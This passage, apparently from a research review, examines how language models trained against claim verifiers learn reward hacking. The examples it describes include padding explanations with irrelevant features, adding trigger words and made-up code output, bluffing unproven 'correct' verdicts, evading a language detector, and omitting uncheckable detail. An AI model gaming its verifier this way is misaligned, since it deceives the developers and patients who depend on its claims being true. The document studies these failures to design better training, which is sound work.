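The published rates do not rule out even the last explanation, that the model only added supported claims. It would have needed 76% more claims to reduce the uncertain share from 3.64% to 2.07% this way. The refuted share would then have fallen to 2.66%, close to the reported 2.45%. An increase that large seems unlikely, but the team does not report how many claims the answers contained.

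The small drop on HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. An answer loses points for a missing detail only if the grading criteria include it, and rarer details are the least likely to be included.

An audit could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same questions to the versions with and without the penalty and count the claims in each answer. They would then check whether each uncertain claim from the version without the penalty disappeared, became vaguer or stayed in the other version's answer. Doctors with access to the full papers would judge whether a random sample of claims was true, without knowing which version wrote each claim or what verdict it got. If 150 of 200 deleted claims proved true, the second explanation would account for most of the deletions. Baichuan-M3 has open weights, so outsiders could run the audit if they also had the version without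 the penalty.

Masimov and colleagues did a similar audit of another system, in which GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against European guidelines. They examined all 606 claims the verifier had refuted, and a doctor confirmed which were real hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
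| The verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

The system also rewrote each refuted claim up to three times, stopping if the verifier accepted it. After the researchers grouped repeated claims, there were 18 that another source supported. Rewriting weakened 11 of these, although nothing was medically wrong with them. Of the 75 claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake, 15 became false after rewriting. These changes happened within single answers, without any training, but a penalty could train a policy to make similar changes.

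The doctor, who did not see the verdicts, also reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. If 3.2% of Baichuan-M3's supported claims were also wrong, about 31 in every 1,000 of its claims would be false but marked "supported", more than the 25 that its verifier refuted. Baichuan's verifier may be more accurate because it can search repeatedly, whereas GPT-4.1-mini saw only five passages per claim. But Baichuan's team compared only its extractor with a stronger model and does not report how often doctors agree with the verifier's verdicts.

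### Later Baichuan models

Baichuan's later models search for evidence when they answer. TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 2.6% for M3 Plus, which links each medical conclusion to a paragraph in a research paper. Readers can check that paragraph if they have access to the paper.

*Baichuan-M4* (2026), the company's report on its next main model, gives a rate of 3.3%. *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, adds Baichuan's figures for competitors on the same measure: 3.8% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The M4 report does not divide its 3.3% into refuted and uncertain claims or state whether training still penalised both. It does state that M4's skin-disease tool earns no reward for a diagnosis without a complete chain of evidence.

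All these rates come from Baichuan's own tests, and no outside group appears to have published an audit of its verdicts.

### Other medical models trained on claim verdicts

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses a stricter rule for a model that searches medical sources before it answers. Each claim in the model's summary of the evidence must cite a retrieved document that supports it. If any claim fails this test, the model gets no reward for a correct answer. Baichuan, by contrast, withholds its factuality penalty until the task score is high.

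When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, 31.8% of claims had no citation or cited a document that did not support them, up from 16.5% before reinforcement learning. With the stricter rule, the share was 4.7%. The rule did not reduce accuracy on medical exam questions, which was about 75% with either reward. The result is more convincing because the model that judged the claims in the test was different from the one used in training.

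Because the model and the verifier use the same documents, this approach also avoids penalising the model for using evidence the verifier lacks. But the model searches PubMed abstracts, not full papers. If a fact appears only in the full text, the model has to leave it out or lose the reward.

In *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Baidu trained models to explain medical reports to patients. Their verifier is more lenient, accepting a claim without explicit evidence if it reflects medical consensus. To discourage padding, the reward credits only claims that are also relevant to the patient's report or question. Like VeriScore, it combines the share of claims that pass with a measure of coverage.

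This training raised the share of supported claims from 93.5% to 96.6% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Its answers also covered more of the required points, up from 60.7% to 72.2%, so the model did not become more accurate by leaving out detail. In a blind comparison, doctors preferred its answers to those of a model trained only to imitate reference answers. But the consensus rule mainly protects familiar facts. A new finding from a paywalled trial is unlikely to be part of the consensus, so the verifier could still reject it.

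The verifier in Alibaba's medical model let through nearly two-thirds of incorrect claims. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quark Medical Alignment* that the verifier, which compares claims with retrieved documents, recognised 91.6% of correct claims but only 34.6% of incorrect ones.

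## Training against verifiers that are too lenient

A verifier that accepts nearly two-thirds of wrong claims, as Alibaba's did, rewards many false answers. In medicine, developers struggle to measure what a model learns from such a verifier, because they cannot quickly check whether each claim is true. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which software can compute the correct score for every answer. In training against one lenient verifier, the score the verifier gave ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

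### A task with a computable true score

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control gate, a list of rules that determines whether software such as an AI agent may take an action. The gate checks ten features of a request, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and applies the first rule that matches. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute the gate's decision for each.

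The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. Suppose the only blocking rule stops interns from sending data to public websites. The role and the destination then fully explain why the gate blocked an intern's request, because changing the other eight features would not alter the decision. A program can confirm this by checking every combination of those eight features.

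The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a complete minimal explanation that the model cites. An explanation that cites the role, the destination and six irrelevant features has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.40.

Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened this verifier in seven ways and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against each version for 150 steps. In the table, "wrong preferences" is how often a verifier favours the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

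| Verifier | Weakness | Wrong preferences | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 19% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 45% | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature as cited or not cited 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
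| Out of date | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell some similar features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | Uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |

### Padding, silence and harmless errors

The sufficiency verifier is lenient because an extra feature can never lower its score. The average number of features the model cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier gave it 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have prevented this.

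The true score penalises irrelevant reasons even if they describe the request accurately. The experiment is therefore evidence that a lenient verifier leads a model to pad its answers, as the conflict-only reward did with irrelevant true statements, but not that it leads a model to invent facts.

The model soon stopped learning from the outcome-only verifier. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps, all eight answers in a group scored 1 and their advantages were zero.

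The out-of-date verifier did no measurable harm, although its final scores were 0.31 and 0.38 too low. It still ranked the explanations in nearly the right order, and the advantages depend mostly on that order. The model also had the current rules in its prompt. In the case of the outdated tax announcement, the model did not have the current rules, and a verifier relying on the announcement would have ranked the wrong deduction above the right one.

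In these runs, a formula fits the drop in true score compared with exact training. It multiplies the rate of wrong preferences by the share of steps that had any training signal, and then by 1.81 for lenient verifiers or 0.77 for strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 0.209 × 0.547 × 1.81 = 0.21, and the actual drop was 0.20. The same amount of misranking therefore lowered the true score about 2.3 times as much with a lenient verifier as with a strict one.

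### What did and did not replicate

The researchers rewrote the training software and repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times, varying the model and technical settings. The true score was lower than with exact training in all ten runs, and in seven the drop exceeded two standard errors. The model also cited more features than the exact control in every run. Lenient verifiers again did more damage for the same amount of misranking, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 was imprecise, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

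The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers ruled out three technical explanations and could not find the cause. Stronger models may lose more. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 at first, but 0.087 after more initial training had made it better at the task.

When tested on five real access policies it had not seen, the padded model cited nearly every feature. It had the highest combined score of any version because long lists of reasons happened to score well on those policies, but its precision tied for the lowest. An overall score can therefore hide this kind of reward hacking even when the scoring is exact.

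All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters and did one narrow task, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage to expect in a medical or legal system. They are still good evidence that a lenient verifier can cause padding.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They describe a verifier by two rates. The false-positive rate *ρ*⁺ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate *ρ*⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

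*J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻

Alibaba's verifier had a false-positive rate of 65.4% and a false-negative rate of 8.4%, so *J* is 0.26. If its errors were random, correct claims would still receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, and training would go in the right direction at roughly a quarter of the speed. Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions (*J* = 0.2), and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

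Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to produce that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums with decimals, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. OLMo3-7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, but its accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

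The difference came from what the model learned to do along with the word. It could put "Certainly" in front of sound arithmetic. To use "python", it wrote code-like text and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on how often the model already showed the behaviour before training and whether that behaviour tended to go with correct answers. A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the result. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at the start.

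### Claims that always pass

Under the lenient default, a type of claim that never has retrievable evidence works like one of these words. The verifier accepts every claim of that type, so its false-positive rate is 100%, its false-negative rate is 0% and *J* is 0. The strict default rejects them all, which swaps the two rates and leaves *J* at 0. Neither default helps the policy distinguish true claims of this type from false ones.

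As in the ten-claim example, the policy can raise the lenient score by making more such claims. In the following invented example, a third of the checkable claims and half of the uncheckable claims are false. The verifier catches nine in ten of the false checkable claims.

| Per 100 claims | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 90 | 60 |
| Uncheckable claims | 10 | 40 |
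| Lenient score | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Strict score | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| True precision | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| False claims accepted under the lenient default | 8 of 35 (23%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The verifier checks each kind of claim as well after training as before, but its overall false-positive rate more than doubles. Testing the verifier on the original model's answers would not predict this increase.

The number of questions an error affects also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. A wrong answer rewarded on one question earns no reward on the others, and because all the questions share the same model weights, the model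 becomes less likely to give that answer to any question.

When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16% but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average. A missing document about one company resembles the first case. Missing consensus estimates would be closer to the second, because they affect claims about many companies.

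### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot detect false claims that the verifier accepted from the training logs alone, even if the logs contain every answer, verdict and model update. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 uncheckable claims. Whether all of them are true or 400 are false, the verdicts and the training that follows are identical, so the logs are too. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer false claims without also losing true ones.

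In their experiment, a small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

The researchers then checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct. They used the results to make the known errors less likely, while adjusting each update so that it did not slow the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. The proof and the correction both assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but most claim verifiers sometimes do.

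Occasionally using a perfect verifier can also help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it every tenth step mostly removed the harm when accuracy had stopped rising but not collapsed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step. For professional claims, the perfect verifier would have to be an expert with access to the sources. If a run had 800,000 claims and a tenth were uncertain, auditing a quarter of those would take 20,000 expert checks. This audit would also miss false claims that the verifier marks as supported, such as those about bixonimania.

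### Paying for an assertion without proof

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study reward schemes that accept one kind of assertion without checking it. In their main example, a model has to judge whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and software can test that input. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the scheme rewards the answer "correct" without proof.

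On a buggy program, "correct" always earns the fixed amount *b*. "Buggy" earns *r* if the model's input exposes the error, which happens with probability *p*. The honest answer therefore pays more on average only if

*pr*/*b* > 1

One of the models found a valid input 73.5% of the time. If both answers earned the same reward, training should teach this model to call every program correct. To prevent this, the reward for a proven bug would have to be at least 1.36 times (1/0.735) the reward for calling a program correct.

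The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school maths. No run above the threshold collapsed into giving almost only the unproven answer. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the model got better at producing proofs before it stopped attempting them. To confirm this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards given at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine with a real checker did not.

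Too large a reward for proof caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training.

In the logic puzzles, the models that learned to bluff retained the information needed to distinguish true cases from false ones. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the models' internal activations before training could still separate the two afterward.

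The same comparison applies to the lenient default, although Bottman and Oblomkov did not test claim verifiers. An uncheckable claim always scores 1, while a checkable claim scores 1 unless the verifier refutes it, so the uncheckable claim scores higher on average. Giving uncertain claims half credit would make the checkable claim score higher on a familiar subject where 90% of checkable claims pass, but not on an obscure one where only 40% do. Half credit can still favour deletion, as FactBench's score does.

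"I don't know" can also be the safe answer. In the maths test, a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −*λ*. The model's accuracy, *p*, was 70.1%, so abstaining has the higher expected score once *λ* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 2.3. In the experiment, the model still answered at a penalty of about 2.9 but had stopped answering at about 9. Developers who want a model to abstain on claims without evidence therefore have to account for its accuracy when they set the penalty.

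### When false negatives do more harm

In some experiments, however, verifiers that were too strict did more harm than lenient ones. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the rewards of two small models learning school maths. False negatives (correct answers marked wrong) lowered accuracy faster than false positives (wrong answers marked correct), and sampling more answers per question did not close the gap. One likely reason is that weak models produce few correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and the verifier rejects that attempt, all eight answers score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

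False negatives are also common outside such experiments. *TinyV* reports that verifiers wrongly rejected more than 38% of model answers on a large maths dataset, and that adding a small second verifier to catch these errors raised pass rates by up to 10%. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that both kinds of error harmed training on programming tasks. When some tests rejected correct programs, the model stopped improving early, possibly because it had learned to avoid methods that worked.

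The studies do not agree on which kind of random error is worse. In one programming study that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy was 20.8% without verifier errors. With *J* at 0.3 in both cases, it was 16.0% when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mostly false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explicitly declines to conclude from its results that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

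Even systematic false positives can be harmless if the model does not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose original tests accepted some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged.

These results are a good reason not to treat the strict default as safe, but they are weaker evidence about the lenient default, because its errors are not random. A policy can make an uncheckable claim in any answer, and models already make such claims before any training. The strict default's errors are also systematic. When Egashira and colleagues gave no reward for correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to add odd repetitions that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. A policy trained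 under the strict default has an even easier way to get the reward, which is to leave out the uncheckable detail.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have measured whether training on search-based verdicts makes a model produce more uncheckable claims. Baichuan's model made uncertain claims less often under a strict penalty, but the company trained no lenient version for comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues noticed vaguer answers after training with the VeriScore reward but did not count how many claims lacked evidence.

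A direct test would need questions for which researchers have all the evidence and can hide part of it from the verifier. For example, they could use medical trials with free full text and let the verifier read only the abstracts. They could then use the full papers to determine whether each claim was true, including claims the verifier could not check.

The researchers would train copies of one model under the strict default, the lenient default and exclusion. For each rule, they would also train a copy with the same amount of evidence missing at random, so that no kind of claim was always uncheckable. They would train a final copy with a verifier that had all the evidence. Each version would need several runs because the damage varied so much in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

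The main measurements, taken before and after training, are the number of claims per answer that can be checked only against the hidden text and the share of those claims that are true. Counting claims per answer avoids the problem with Baichuan's percentages. Detecting a fall in the true share from 70% to 60% would take roughly 350 such claims from each version of the model, or more if claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

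If policies exploit the lenient default, the copy trained under it should make more claims that the verifier cannot check than the copy trained with randomly missing evidence, and a smaller share of those claims should be true. If it makes more of these claims but the share that are true does not fall, the policy has learned to add uncheckable detail, which could be useful to a doctor. If neither the number nor the share changes, the lenient default is safer than the experiments with gates and trigger words suggest, at least for models of that size. Under the strict default, the researchers would check whether the policy had stopped reporting true results that appear only in the full papers.
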